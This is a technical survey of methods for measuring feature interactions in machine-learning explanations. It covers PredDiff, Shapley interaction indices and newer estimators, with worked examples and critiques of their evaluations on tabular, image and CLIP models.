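Suppose a sentiment model scores a sentence 2 when it contains both "not" and "bad", −1 with only "not", −3 with only "bad", and 0 with neither. The dividends are −1 for "not", −3 for "bad", and 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 for the pair.

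| Query | Groups it selects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "not" AND "bad" | the pair | 6 |
| "not" without "bad" | "not" | −1 |
| "bad" without "not" | "bad" | −3 |
| "not" | "not", the pair | 5 |
| "not" is absent | "bad" | −3 |

The score of 5 for "not" is its PredDiff relevance, 2 − (−3). The score for its absence is the prediction without it. A query can also refer to a whole phrase, which counts as present if the group contains at least one of its words. The phrase's score is then the drop in the prediction from removing all of it.

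In a longer sentence, "not AND bad" also selects every larger group that contains both words. For A and B in the three-feature example, the query's score is the shielded joint effect, 2 + 6 = 8. Schnake and colleagues obtain this score without computing any dividends. They add the drops in the prediction from removing each feature alone and subtract the drop from removing both. This requires only four average predictions, however long the sentence is.

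These scores give every dividend a weight of 1. For single features, dividing each dividend by the number of features in its group before adding them up gives Shapley values. Schnake and colleagues generalise this to any list of queries that covers every group. They divide each dividend by the number of queries on the list that select it, so the scores add up to the prediction.

They can also search for the query that best summarises a prediction. They represent each query as a list of ones and zeros showing which groups of features it selects, and choose the query whose list correlates most strongly with the dividends. To limit the computation, they consider only groups of up to four features. The chosen query, such as "not AND bad", describes which dividends are large, and doesn't necessarily match the rule that the model follows. For example, if the model computes Y OR Z, the dividends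 at (1, 1) are 1/4 for Y, 1/4 for Z and −1/4 for the pair. With equal weights, "Y OR Z" has a correlation of only 0.17 with these dividends, compared with 0.52 for "Y without Z".

### Shapley interaction indices

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, describe interaction methods as rules for distributing dividends, which they call synergies. If we want scores only for single features and pairs, each rule must specify what happens to the dividends of larger sets, such as the 6 for the product ABC.

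The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between two features over all sets of other features that could be present. The interaction between A and B is 2 when C is absent and 8 when C is present, so the index is 5. With more features, the average gives each set size the same total weight. The index for a pair therefore equals the pair's own dividend plus half of every three-way dividend that includes the pair, a third of every four-way dividend that includes it, and so on.

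The Shapley-Taylor index has a maximum order, which is 2 here because we stop at pairs. It leaves the dividends of single features unchanged and divides the dividend of each larger group equally among the pairs in that group. The product ABC contains three pairs, so each pair receives 2, a third of the product's dividend.

Faith-Shap treats the scores as a simplified model. It chooses the single and pairwise scores whose sums best reproduce the average predictions for all sets of known features, with an exact match required for the empty and the full input. The best fit turns the three-way dividend of 6 into 3 for each pair and −1 for each single feature.

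| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A, B | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 14 | 14 |

The first column adds up to more than 14 because its single scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole prediction. A common correction subtracts half of each pair's score from the single score of each feature in the pair. In this example, the corrected scores equal those of Faith-Shap. The two methods differ when there are four or more features: the corrected index gives each pair 1/3 of a four-way dividend, while Faith-Shap gives it 3/10.

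All three methods use the same dividends and differ only in how they divide the 6, so none of these columns is the correct one. Shapley-Taylor is the easiest to interpret for single features because their scores contain no interactions. Faith-Shap's scores are better for predicting what happens when we remove other combinations of features. But its score of 0 for A can be confusing, because A adds 1 to the prediction when it is the only feature we know.

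PredDiff's shielded joint effect of 8 is the part of the Shapley interaction index in which all other features are present. Blücher and colleagues prove this for pairs of single features, provided that both methods use the same replacement values. With N features, this part has a weight of 1/(N − 1) in the index, which is 1/2 for three features and about 2% for 50 image regions. The rest of the weight goes to inputs with at least one other feature missing. The two measures can therefore differ greatly in principle, even if they produce similar maps on some images. PredDiff's measure needs far fewer predictions and stays closer to the actual input, but it can't show how two features interact when others are missing.

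### The index and additive models

Blücher and colleagues argue that the Shapley interaction index fails the no-interaction property when we remove features conditionally. Gevaert and Saeys give a simple example, the model x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. If we know only x₁, we expect x₂ to be r times x₁, so the average prediction is (1 + r)x₁. The same holds for x₂, and the index is:

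x₁ + x₂ − (1 + r)x₁ − (1 + r)x₂ = −r(x₁ + x₂)

At x₁ = x₂ = 1 and r = 0.5, the index gives an interaction of −1 for an additive model. (Gevaert and Saeys get a different value because of a slip in the conditional averages, but their conclusion is right.) The index can even give an interaction with a feature that the model ignores. For the model x₁, the same calculation gives −rx₂.

The axioms behind the index guarantee no interaction for a player who always contributes the same amount, but Gevaert and Saeys point out that these axioms apply to the game and not to the model. When features are correlated, learning x₂ is less informative if we already know x₁, so x₂'s contribution to the game varies even though the model simply adds it. Gevaert and Saeys therefore propose separate axioms that refer directly to the model.

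Another problem is that the index also averages over cases in which other features are missing. Suppose that X is the true temperature and that Y and Z are two thermometer readings, each equal to X plus an independent error. X and both errors have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is Y + Z. When X is present, the readings are independent given X, so their interaction is 0. When X is missing, each reading helps to predict the other. If both readings are 2, the average prediction is 4 with both, 3 with only one and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2. The index averages 0 and −2 to get −1, whereas PredDiff's joint effect is 0.

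Marginal removal solves the problem for numerical outputs, as Blücher and colleagues acknowledge, because the replacements then do not depend on the known features. So PredDiff has an advantage only if we require conditional replacements. It can then condition on the remaining features and still give zero for an additive model, whereas the index has to ignore every dependence between known and removed features to do so.

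For classifiers, Blücher and colleagues define two features Y and Z as non-interacting if they are independent within each class, given the remaining features. The index also covers cases in which the remaining features are missing, so Y and Z must also be independent within each class without them. Often they are not. For example, two symptoms that become more common with age may be independent among patients of the same age who have a disease, but not among all patients who have it. The paper's main text correctly concludes that the index does not satisfy the no-interaction property. The last sentence of the appendix on this point says the opposite, evidently because a "not" is missing.

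The conclusion about the index is right, but it doesn't make PredDiff the better measure for classifiers, because PredDiff fails the same test, as the clinic example showed. For the patient with two positive tests, the index with conditional removal is −0.64 bits for both "disease" and "healthy". PredDiff with a factorising imputer gives 0.13 bits for "disease" and 1.17 bits for "healthy". All four values should be zero, so PredDiff is closer for "disease" and the index is closer for "healthy".

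### Gradients instead of removal

If a model is differentiable, we can measure interactions with second derivatives. The derivative of the prediction with respect to both x₁ and x₂ shows how the model's sensitivity to x₁ changes as x₂ changes, and it is zero everywhere if the model only adds the two. Integrated Hessians averages these second derivatives along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the formula for a pair:

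interaction = 2(x₁ − x₁′)(x₂ − x₂′) × ∫∫ s t ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ (x′ + s t(x − x′)) ds dt

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The formula comes from applying integrated gradients twice, first to the model and then to the attributions. For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, the second derivative is always 1 and the double integral is 1/4, so the interaction is half the product. The other half is split equally between the two features' main effects. The Harsanyi dividend instead assigns the entire product to the pair.

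We can apply integrated gradients more than twice to score larger groups, but the scores become harder to interpret. Three applications to the product x₁x₂x₃ assign only 2/9 of it to the three features as a group, 2/9 to each pair, and 1/27 to each single feature. These shares add up to the whole product, but they attribute 7/9 of a pure three-way interaction to pairs and single features.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a gradient method's scores for products of powers, such as x₁²x₂, determine its scores for every function that can be written as a power series. Choosing a method therefore means choosing how to divide such products. Integrated gradients gives two thirds of x₁²x₂ to x₁ and one third to x₂, while the Shapley value with a baseline of zero gives each half, because it uses only each feature's baseline and observed values.

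Gradient methods do not require sampling replacements, but they do require a baseline and the model's derivatives. Many image networks use rectified linear units, which make the output piecewise linear, so the networks' second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when the features interact strongly. PredDiff avoids this problem because it uses only the model's predictions.

### Detecting an interaction and measuring its contribution

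Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, who introduced Archipelago in 2020, object to all measures of this kind because the size of a departure from additivity doesn't measure how much the interacting features contribute to the prediction. Archipelago therefore uses non-additivity only to detect interactions. It then scores each interacting group by its total contribution, which *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations* gives as the prediction with only that group's features at their observed values, minus the prediction for the baseline.

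Suppose either "terrible" or "awful" alone changes a review's sentiment score from 0 to −4, and both together change it to −5. The shielded joint effect is −5 + 4 + 4 = 3. Someone who sees a score of +3 between the two words on a map could easily conclude that together they make the review more positive. Archipelago would give the pair a score of −5, which is much closer to what most people would expect.

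Using raw effects does not solve the problem. Together, "terrible" and "awful" lower the review's score and have a raw joint effect of −3, which has the expected sign. But in the earlier example, "not" and "bad" together raise the score by 2 and have a raw joint effect of −6. Both effects are negative because each pair scores higher than the sum of its words' separate scores.

The decomposition already includes the group's total contribution, which is the drop from removing both sets. For "terrible" and "awful", the total is −5, and the shielded effects split it into −4 for each word and a joint effect of +3. The total alone would not distinguish these words from two that contribute −2.5 each and don't interact. The objection therefore applies to explanations that show only joint effects, as interaction maps usually do, but not to the decomposition as a whole. We should report the total alongside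 the joint effect.

Even the total depends on which other features are present. For A and B in the three-feature example, Archipelago's formula gives 5 with a baseline of zero, because it leaves out C. Removing A and B from the full input lowers the prediction by 11, because this also removes the product ABC.

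## Estimating the effects: sampling, cost and tests on known functions

Main and joint effects are combinations of average predictions. For a simple formula we can calculate these averages exactly, but for a trained model we have to estimate them from a limited number of replacement values. Each estimate therefore has a sampling error, and reducing it takes more runs of the model.

### The algorithm for one pair

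For a model with a numerical output, we estimate the raw joint effect of Y and Z as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact input.
2. Draw one replacement for Y and one for Z from the imputer, given the remaining features x.
3. Run the model three times: with only Y replaced, with only Z replaced, and with both replaced.
4. Add the two predictions with one set replaced, then subtract the prediction with both replaced and the intact prediction.
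5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new draw, and average the results.

The same runs also give the two main effects. For a classifier, we average the probabilities for each kind of removal before taking logarithms. If we want a factorising imputer, we also swap one set's values between two draws before the runs that replace both sets.

Blücher and colleagues calculate error bars with the bootstrap, which requires no further model runs. With 200 draws, we pick 200 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the effect. We repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and use the range of the middle 95% of the recalculated effects as the error bar. When resampling, we have to keep together the predictions from one draw, as well as any two draws that swapped parts, because they are not independent.

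The error bar covers only sampling error. In the clinic example, more draws would shrink it around a joint effect of 0.13 bits, although the correct value for a non-interacting classifier is zero. The error bar also leaves out any error caused by a poor imputer.

### Why the removals should share draws

Take the model 2Y + 3Z + 4YZ at y = 1, z = 2 again, and suppose that Y and Z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If all three removals use the same replacement pair, step 4 gives −4(1 − Y)(2 − Z). The terms 2Y and 3Z cancel, and the result has variance 96. If each removal uses its own draws, nothing cancels, and the variance is the sum of the variances of the three predictions, 100 + 49 + 29 = 178. We then need almost twice as many draws for the same precision.

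The difference is greater when there is no interaction. For the model 2Y + 3Z, shared draws give an estimate of exactly zero every time. With 100 separate draws for each removal, the estimate has a standard error of 0.51, so noise could easily be mistaken for a weak interaction.

For a classifier, sharing draws does not guarantee this cancellation, because we take logarithms after averaging. Average log-odds avoid this problem.

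### How many model runs it takes

Measuring one pair takes three model runs per draw, plus one run on the intact input. For several pairs, the number of runs depends on the imputer. When a conditional imputer replaces Y for the pair Y and Z, it does not condition on z, so the runs without Y depend on the partner and we have to repeat them for every pair. With a marginal imputer, we can reuse them. The table gives the number of runs for an image with 50 regions and 100 draws.

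| Pairs measured | Conditional imputer | Marginal imputer |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 301 | 301 |
| One reference region with each of the other 49 | 14,701 | 9,901 |
| All 1,225 pairs | 367,501 | 127,501 |

Blücher and colleagues describe this amount of computation as linear and optimal. It is linear in the number of pairs we choose to measure, but the number of possible pairs grows quadratically with the number of features. An image with 500 regions has 124,750 pairs, about 100 times as many as one with 50.

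The paper acknowledges this growth but compares PredDiff unevenly with other methods. KernelSHAP estimates all Shapley values together by regression, and the paper calls a hypothetical extension of it to pairs infeasible even for small images of digits, because the computation required would grow with the square of the number of features. PredDiff's computation grows at the same rate if we measure every pair.

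The paper also gives the computation needed for Shapley interactions as N!, the number of possible orders of N features, but that applies only if we go through every order. We can instead estimate the interaction index for one pair by sampling sets of other features. Each sampled set requires four average predictions, however many features there are. A practical comparison therefore depends on how noisy each method is for a given number of runs.

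### Choosing which pairs to measure

Blücher and colleagues reduce the number of pairs by grouping features into larger sets. They also select features with high relevance and measure interactions only among these features, or between them and all other features. Selecting by relevance can miss strong interactions, for example in logical functions when all four combinations of inputs are equally likely.

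| Function and input | Relevance of each feature | Shielded main effect of each | Shapley value of each | Raw joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| AND at (0, 0) | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| XOR at (1, 1) | −1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/2 |

Selecting features by relevance misses OR and AND, because changing one input alone does not change the output. It does find XOR, a common example of a hidden interaction, because XOR is hidden only from scores that measure one feature while the other is unknown.

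Gosiewska and Biecek use scores of that kind, but they also score every pair and subtract the contributions of its two features, so they don't miss the XOR. They then sort single features and pairs into one list, and the method fixes them in that order. This is safer than selecting features in advance, but it requires measuring all the pairs.

Shapley values would select the features in all three rows of the table, though they take more runs to estimate. A feature that interacts with another can also have a Shapley value of zero. For 2Y + 3Z + 4YZ at y = 1, z = −1, Y has a raw main effect of −2 and a shielded main effect of 2, which average to a Shapley value of 0.

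With tabular data, we can reduce the risk by looking at many inputs. In the OR example, y = 1 has a relevance of 0 when z is 1, but 1/2 when z is 0. Averaging the size of the relevance over the dataset would keep Y on the list, and plotting the relevance against the value of Y would show two levels. This is harder with photographs, because a region of one photograph usually has no counterpart in the others.

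### A known function with four features

Blücher and colleagues demonstrated this kind of plot on the function they also used to test correlated features, but here the four Gaussian features, A to D, were independent. The function includes the term 3B and an interaction between A and B, 2 × (sign of A) × |B|. They trained a random forest on 3,600 samples and explained its predictions using 200 imputations. The relevances of C and D followed the function's sine and cubic curves. The relevance of B split into two branches, which showed that B interacts with another feature.

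If the features have variance 1, the average of |B| is about 0.8, so the plots should show a relevance for B of 3b + 2(|b| − 0.8) when A is positive and 3b − 2(|b| − 0.8) when A is negative. The shielded main effect of B averages over both signs of A, which leaves the straight line 3b. This matches the paper's plot, where these two branches disappear.

The shielded main effect of A jumps by about 3.2 at a = 0. The sign of A changes the average prediction even when B is unknown, so this jump is a genuine main effect, although the paper calls it spurious. The shielded joint effect is therefore 2 × (sign of a) × (|b| − 0.8) rather than the whole interaction term. When a is positive, the interaction term is never negative, but the shielded joint effect is negative for |b| below 0.8 and positive for |b| above 0.8.

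In a comparison of 5 imputations with 50, five were enough to show the general trend but not to separate the branches clearly. This is expected, because the branches are only 0.8 apart at b = 1, while the standard error of B's relevance is about 1.4 with 5 imputations and 0.5 with 50.

The results had a similar shape for a neural network and a Gaussian process, and they agreed qualitatively with the Shapley interaction index. The test confirms that the method can recover a strong interaction between two of four features, but it is a weak test of whether the method can find one among many features.

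### A test with 20 true pairs among 300

In a second experiment, which came closer to that problem, Blücher and colleagues generated 25 Gaussian features with correlations of 0.3 and picked 10 at random. Their function summed the squares of these 10 features and the products of 20 random pairs among them. They added a little noise from the other pairs to make the task harder.

They then checked whether the effect sizes at 200 inputs identified the features and pairs in the function. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen feature or pair in the function scores higher than a randomly chosen one that is not. Guessing gives 0.5.

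| | Model runs | PredDiff | Sampled Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 10 | 0.915 | 0.567 |
| Single features | 600 | 0.925 | 0.801 |
| Pairs | 10 | 0.726 | 0.496 |
| Pairs | 600 | 0.717 | 0.564 |

PredDiff did better in every row, but it did not identify the pairs reliably. Its average precision for pairs at 600 runs was 0.31, compared with 0.09 for the Shapley interaction index and about 0.07 for guessing. Average precision is high only if the true pairs rank near the top. The paper says PredDiff's main effects recovered the relevant features "perfectly", which overstates a score of 0.925.

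Sixty times as many runs did not improve PredDiff's score for pairs, so sampling error is probably not the main obstacle. A likely obstacle is that the joint effect of a product of two features is close to zero whenever either feature is near its expected value, so a pair that does interact can rank low at many inputs.

The choice of ground truth also favours PredDiff, because the test penalises conditional Shapley values for giving credit to correlated features that the model ignores.

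### Mortality predictions from 79 features

To choose which pairs to measure in NHANES, the health survey from the earlier comparison of imputers, Blücher and colleagues ranked its 79 features by the average size of their relevance. They measured interactions only among the top five: age, systolic blood pressure, sex, alkaline phosphatase (an enzyme in the blood) and sedimentation rate (a sign of inflammation).

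With a conditional imputer, this takes 109 runs per draw for each person: 79 for the single relevances and 30 for the ten pairs. Measuring all 3,081 pairs would take 9,243 runs, about 85 times as many. But the ten pairs are 0.3% of the total, so the finding that age and blood pressure interact most strongly applies only to these five features.

The three most important features were the same as in earlier work with Shapley values for trees, although sex and blood pressure swapped ranks. The plots for the two strongest interactions also looked similar to the earlier ones. This agreement is reassuring, but the two methods could share a weakness, and no one knows the true interactions in this dataset.

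### How quickly the estimates settle

To compare the noise of the two methods, Blücher and colleagues used 50 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each divided into about 50 superpixels. They calculated baseline maps of single relevances and of the interactions between the most relevant superpixel and the others, using 1,200 model runs per score. They then recalculated the maps with up to 600 runs per score and compared them with the baseline maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern.

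PredDiff's maps for both relevances and interactions were close to their baseline within about 50 runs, while the Shapley maps were still noisy at 600. PredDiff has less to average over because the Shapley interaction index also varies which other features are missing.

However, the experiment compared each method with its own baseline, so it measured stability rather than accuracy. A method that returned the same meaningless map every time would score a perfect 1. The Shapley baseline was also noisy. If it contained as much noise as signal, even the exact Shapley map would have a similarity of only about 0.71 to it. So we can't tell from this test how close either method was to the correct values. The paper makes a similar point and refers to the experiment with 25 features for evidence of accuracy.

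### Estimating all pairs together

That experiment used a simple Shapley sampler. Newer estimators get more information from each evaluation, where an evaluation is the average prediction for one set of known features.

Permutation sampling reveals the features in a random order and can update the interaction index only for pairs that are adjacent in that order, as *SVARM-IQ* (2024) explains. With 50 features, the formula for the number of evaluations in *SHAP-IQ* (2023) gives 196 per order, and these update only 49 of the 1,225 pairs. The SHAP-IQ method instead samples sets of known features and uses every evaluation to update every pair. An evaluation counts positively for a pair if the set contains both features or neither, and negatively if it contains exactly one.

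The drawback of this reuse is that large predictions make the estimates fluctuate widely even when there is no interaction. For a model that always predicts 1, SHAP-IQ's estimates would scatter around zero, whereas PredDiff's would be exactly zero. SVARM-IQ reduces this noise by grouping the sampled sets by size and by which members of the pair they contain. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) estimates the interactions by weighted regression, which is accurate with many evaluations but has a large number of terms to fit.

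*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which replaces most of the sampling with a second model. It evaluates the original model on a sample of feature sets and trains boosted trees to predict the results. It then calculates the interactions in the trees exactly, which is fast because two features can interact only if they occur on the same path through a tree. It can also use the trees' errors on the sampled sets to estimate a correction.

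The correction makes the method exact once the sample includes every set, but it can add more noise than it removes. For pairs, the bound on its variance is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of evaluations. For groups of three, the bound grows with the square of the number of features. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. In their experiments, the correction helped with larger problems only after more than 10,000 evaluations.

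The tests of ProxySHAP covered 54 datasets, including a version of the NHANES task. It generally had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude. The best earlier methods were KernelSHAP-IQ when many model evaluations were available and ProxySPEX, another tree-based method, when there were few. Many of the explained models were themselves boosted trees, which could favour ProxySHAP, but it kept its advantage on neural networks.

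*CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared several other estimators, but not ProxySHAP. It estimated the Banzhaf interaction index, which, unlike the Shapley index, gives every set of other features the same weight. The paper's own method evaluates each combination of observed and replaced features together with its exact opposite, so all main effects cancel out of the pairwise estimates, much as they do when PredDiff's removals share draws.

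On three tabular datasets with 8, 11 and 14 features, no method was best at every evaluation budget. ProxySPEX often had the lowest error with few evaluations. Faith-Banzhaf-2, which fits single and pairwise terms by regression, was best at the largest budget for every dataset and model. For the two smaller datasets, however, that budget equalled half the number of possible feature combinations, so the result may not hold for problems with many features.

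Average error can also hide mistakes about the sign of an interaction. Kim, Choi and colleagues constructed two functions for which CUBE had the same mean squared error on a particular pair. The estimate had the wrong sign in 1 out of 58 cases on average for one function, and never for the other. This is a good reason to report an error bar for each pair as well as a method's average accuracy.

Modelling interactions better also improves estimates of Shapley values for single features. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression and gets more accurate single-feature estimates if there are at least as many model evaluations as terms. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) reports similar gains on NHANES and other datasets with many features, once there are enough evaluations to detect the interactions.

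These benchmarks do not include PredDiff, because they measure errors relative to Shapley or Banzhaf values, which PredDiff does not estimate. Compute is also hard to compare, because one evaluation may require many model runs. For tabular datasets with more than 25 features, Thies and colleagues average over 50 training examples, so 1,000 evaluations take 50,000 runs. I think PredDiff is still the natural choice for one pair or one reference region. For a map of all pairs, its compute advantage over a simple Shapley sampler is a poor guide to how it compares with methods that reuse every evaluation.

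### Software

The Python package hoocs ("higher-order occlusion") calculates interactions of any order by removing features, and users can add their own imputers. Its PyPI page lists PredDiff and Shapley values among its references and gives the version number as 0.0.1, which suggests an early release. Blücher and colleagues also provide notebooks for repeating their experiments.

The package shapiq estimates Shapley interactions of any order and includes benchmarks for comparing estimators. For problems with up to 16 features, *shapiq* (2024) provides the value of every feature set (at most 65,536), so researchers can test a new estimator against exact answers without running the original model. Thies and colleagues used the package for their comparisons, as did Kim, Choi and colleagues.

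## Interactions in image classifiers

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains more than a billion pairs of pixels, so we measure interactions between regions instead. Blücher and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Divide the image into superpixels with an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
2. Remove each superpixel in turn and calculate its relevance for one class, usually the predicted one.
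3. Choose a reference region, such as the superpixel with the highest relevance.
4. Calculate the joint effect of the reference region with every other superpixel, and colour each superpixel accordingly.

The map depends on the reference region and deliberately leaves out the main effects. If we coloured each superpixel by the total drop from removing it together with the reference region, the main effects would hide the interactions.

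This procedure also leaves most of the image intact. Removing two of 50 superpixels replaces about 4% of the image, whereas a Shapley calculation typically replaces about half of it at a time.

### Handwritten digits

Blücher and colleagues first mapped interactions on MNIST digits. Their classifier, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 units, reached 97.8% accuracy. They divided each digit into about 50 superpixels and drew 600 replacements from a variational autoencoder.

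For both a 4 and a 5, the relevance maps highlighted empty space. Empty space can be relevant because the imputer can fill it with ink, and ink in the gap of a 4 can make it look like a 9. In the interaction maps, the gap in the 5 interacted most with the corner that encloses it, and the central gap in the 4 interacted with the vertical stroke beside it. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the network uses such parts jointly, so that a corner next to an open space counts as evidence for a 5.

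Another possible explanation, suggested by the colour scales of the maps, is that the network simply adds up evidence and is confident in its predictions. For the four digits shown, the relevance scales extend to between 0.01 and 0.2 bits, and the joint-effect scales to between 0.2 and 1 bit. A confident network that adds up evidence can produce this pattern. Suppose two regions each multiply the odds of "5" against "6" by 20, and the odds are even without them. The probability of "5" is then 0.998 with both regions, 0.952 with one and 0.5 with neither. Each region has a relevance of only 0.07 bits, but removing both lowers the score by 1 bit. The joint effect is therefore 0.86 bits, even though the two regions contribute independent evidence.

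The maps may therefore partly show where the image contains more evidence than the network needs to classify it. Mapping the average log-odds of "5" against "6" would help distinguish the two explanations, because the joint effect on that scale is zero in this example.

On randomly selected digits, maps of the Shapley interaction index looked similar to PredDiff's. Where the two methods' single-region scores differed, PredDiff's joint effects usually accounted for part of the difference, as expected, since Shapley values already include a share of the interactions. However, as in the mortality study, the two methods could share a weakness.

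### Birds

For a test on photographs, Blücher and colleagues took VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned it on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They removed superpixels with the colour-histogram imputer, using 100 draws.

They showed five randomly selected photographs, to which the network gave class probabilities between 0.15 and 0.98. On each, they drew curves for the most positive and most negative joint effects of the three most relevant superpixels. They did the same for three random superpixels.

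The largest interactions were between the superpixels that were also the most relevant individually, while the random superpixels had only small joint effects. This contrast partly follows from the arithmetic, because a random superpixel often covers background that never affects the network's output, and such a region cannot have a joint effect. The result therefore confirms that the measure behaves sensibly, but we learn little from it about how the network recognises birds.

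The curves between distant parts of a photograph are more interesting because those regions do not share a border or a texture. Blücher and colleagues suggest that these curves could be signs of more complex reasoning, but leave that question for future work.

The evidence for interactions in both studies is mainly visual. The numerical comparison on MNIST measured how quickly the maps settled, and the bird study gives no score for the accuracy of its curves. Five photographs also can't show whether, for example, a particular species' bill and wing usually interact.

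### Eyes and mouths

Interactions are easier to compare across images if every image has the same parts. Schnake and colleagues used faces from FER2013, a dataset of about 30,000 images covering seven expressions. Their classifier was a vision transformer with around 90% accuracy. They marked the eyes and mouth with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, and treated the rest of the image as a third region.

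They traced the prediction back through the network instead of replacing pixels, and assigned a share of it to every combination of regions. They then added up these shares with logical queries. In their example images, "eyes AND mouth" had little influence on either "happy" or "sad". The mouth without the eyes contributed most to "happy", and the eyes without the mouth to "sad". That seems reasonable, since a smile is a clear sign of happiness but a sad person's mouth can look neutral. Across a larger set of faces, the mouth also favoured "happy" over "sad", and the eyes favoured "sad", though somewhat less clearly.

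The eyes and mouth thus acted largely separately from each other, but not necessarily from the rest of the face, because the query "mouth without eyes" includes the combination of the mouth with the third region. In one face for which Schnake and colleagues list all the shares, the two largest were for that combination and for the third region alone.

Schnake and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict the network's output when part of a face is hidden. The score for a missing mouth is the sum of all the shares that do not involve the mouth. They compared this score with the network's prediction after an inpainting algorithm had filled in the mouth, and did the same for the eyes. The scores correlated with the predictions in both cases, but the researchers do not report a correlation coefficient.

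If they had calculated the scores by removing the mouth, this comparison would have been trivial, because the score would be the prediction without the mouth. It is informative because the scores came from the unaltered face. But it does not test the finding that the eyes and mouth barely interact, because that would also require predictions for faces with both missing. An inpainted face is also only a rough substitute for one wearing a face mask or sunglasses, since these add an object to the image.

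### Interacting groups of pixels

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) searches for interactions between individual pixels. The method starts with the pixel that scores highest on integrated gradients within one of SAM's segments. It calculates the second derivative of the class score with respect to this pixel and every other pixel, and adds the pixels for which the result exceeds 0.5 to a group. The search continues from the new pixels until the group reaches its maximum size of 2,000 pixel values for ImageNet or 3,000 for the bird photographs. The method repeats this search to find five groups. Mehrotra and colleagues replace rectified linear units with a smooth approximation to get useful second derivatives.

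The method scores a group by moving the image from a baseline to its actual values and measuring how strongly the class score responds to a change in the group's pixels. It repeats this for random subsets of the group and adds the absolute values of all the responses.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe the sum as an estimate of a Harsanyi dividend, but a dividend subtracts what smaller groups already contribute, while their formula only adds. The score, like Archipelago's, therefore measures the influence of a group of interacting pixels, not the size of their interaction. It can't be negative, so it doesn't distinguish pixels that reinforce each other from those that make each other redundant.

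The search also keeps only positive second derivatives, so it would miss a simple combination such as a bright pixel next to a dark one. If the class score contains the product of one pixel's brightness and another's darkness, its second derivative with respect to the two pixels' brightness is negative.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on 1,000 correctly classified images for each of four networks and two datasets. Their main metric, ROAD, is a form of pixel flipping that removes the highest-scoring pixels first and fills the gaps with noisy linear imputation. Higher ROAD scores are better.

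| Dataset and network | Integrated gradients | MoXI | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Birds, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Birds, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
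| Birds, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In every row, H-Sets did better than MoXI, which builds up groups of image patches. But DeepLIFT, which scores each pixel separately, did better than H-Sets in two rows. A method can therefore do well on ROAD without detecting interactions, so H-Sets' good scores are only indirect evidence that it finds the right interactions.

The maps were also concentrated on few pixels, with a Gini index between 0.89 and 0.98, where 0 means that all pixels have equal scores and 1 means that a single pixel has the entire score. H-Sets was not consistently the best on a third metric, the correlation between a random group's scores and the effect of removing the group. Another method scored higher on DenseNet for both datasets, and almost every method's average correlation was below 0.15.

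H-Sets took between 16 and 46 seconds per image on average, depending on the network and dataset. Integrated gradients took less than 0.3 seconds.

### Matching image regions with words

CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for the text, and the model compares the two lists. We can use CLIP as a classifier by letting it choose between captions such as "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a stork". Because the score depends on both inputs, we may want to know which image region goes with which word.

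Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start with four similarity scores:

similarity(image, caption) − similarity(black image, caption) − similarity(image, padding) + similarity(black image, padding)

Here, "padding" is a caption made only of filler symbols. The method takes the shielded joint effect of the whole image and the whole caption, with fixed replacements, and divides it among all pairs of an image patch and a word. To do this, it follows each network's output as its input moves from the replacement to the actual value. Because the two networks work separately, the method needs only the first derivatives of each, which it multiplies, so it avoids the problem of vanishing second derivatives.

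They tested the pair scores on about 3,500 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, which marks objects with boxes. For OpenAI's original CLIP, the highest-scoring patch for an object's name lay inside the object's box in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the best rival method. Removing the highest-scoring patches also reduced the similarity fastest, with an area under the curve of 16.3, compared with 20.3 for the next best method and 20.5 for random removal.

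The scores can also reveal mismatches. When a photograph and its caption contained two objects, the total score between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The score between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, which suggests that CLIP often treats the wrong object as evidence against a match.

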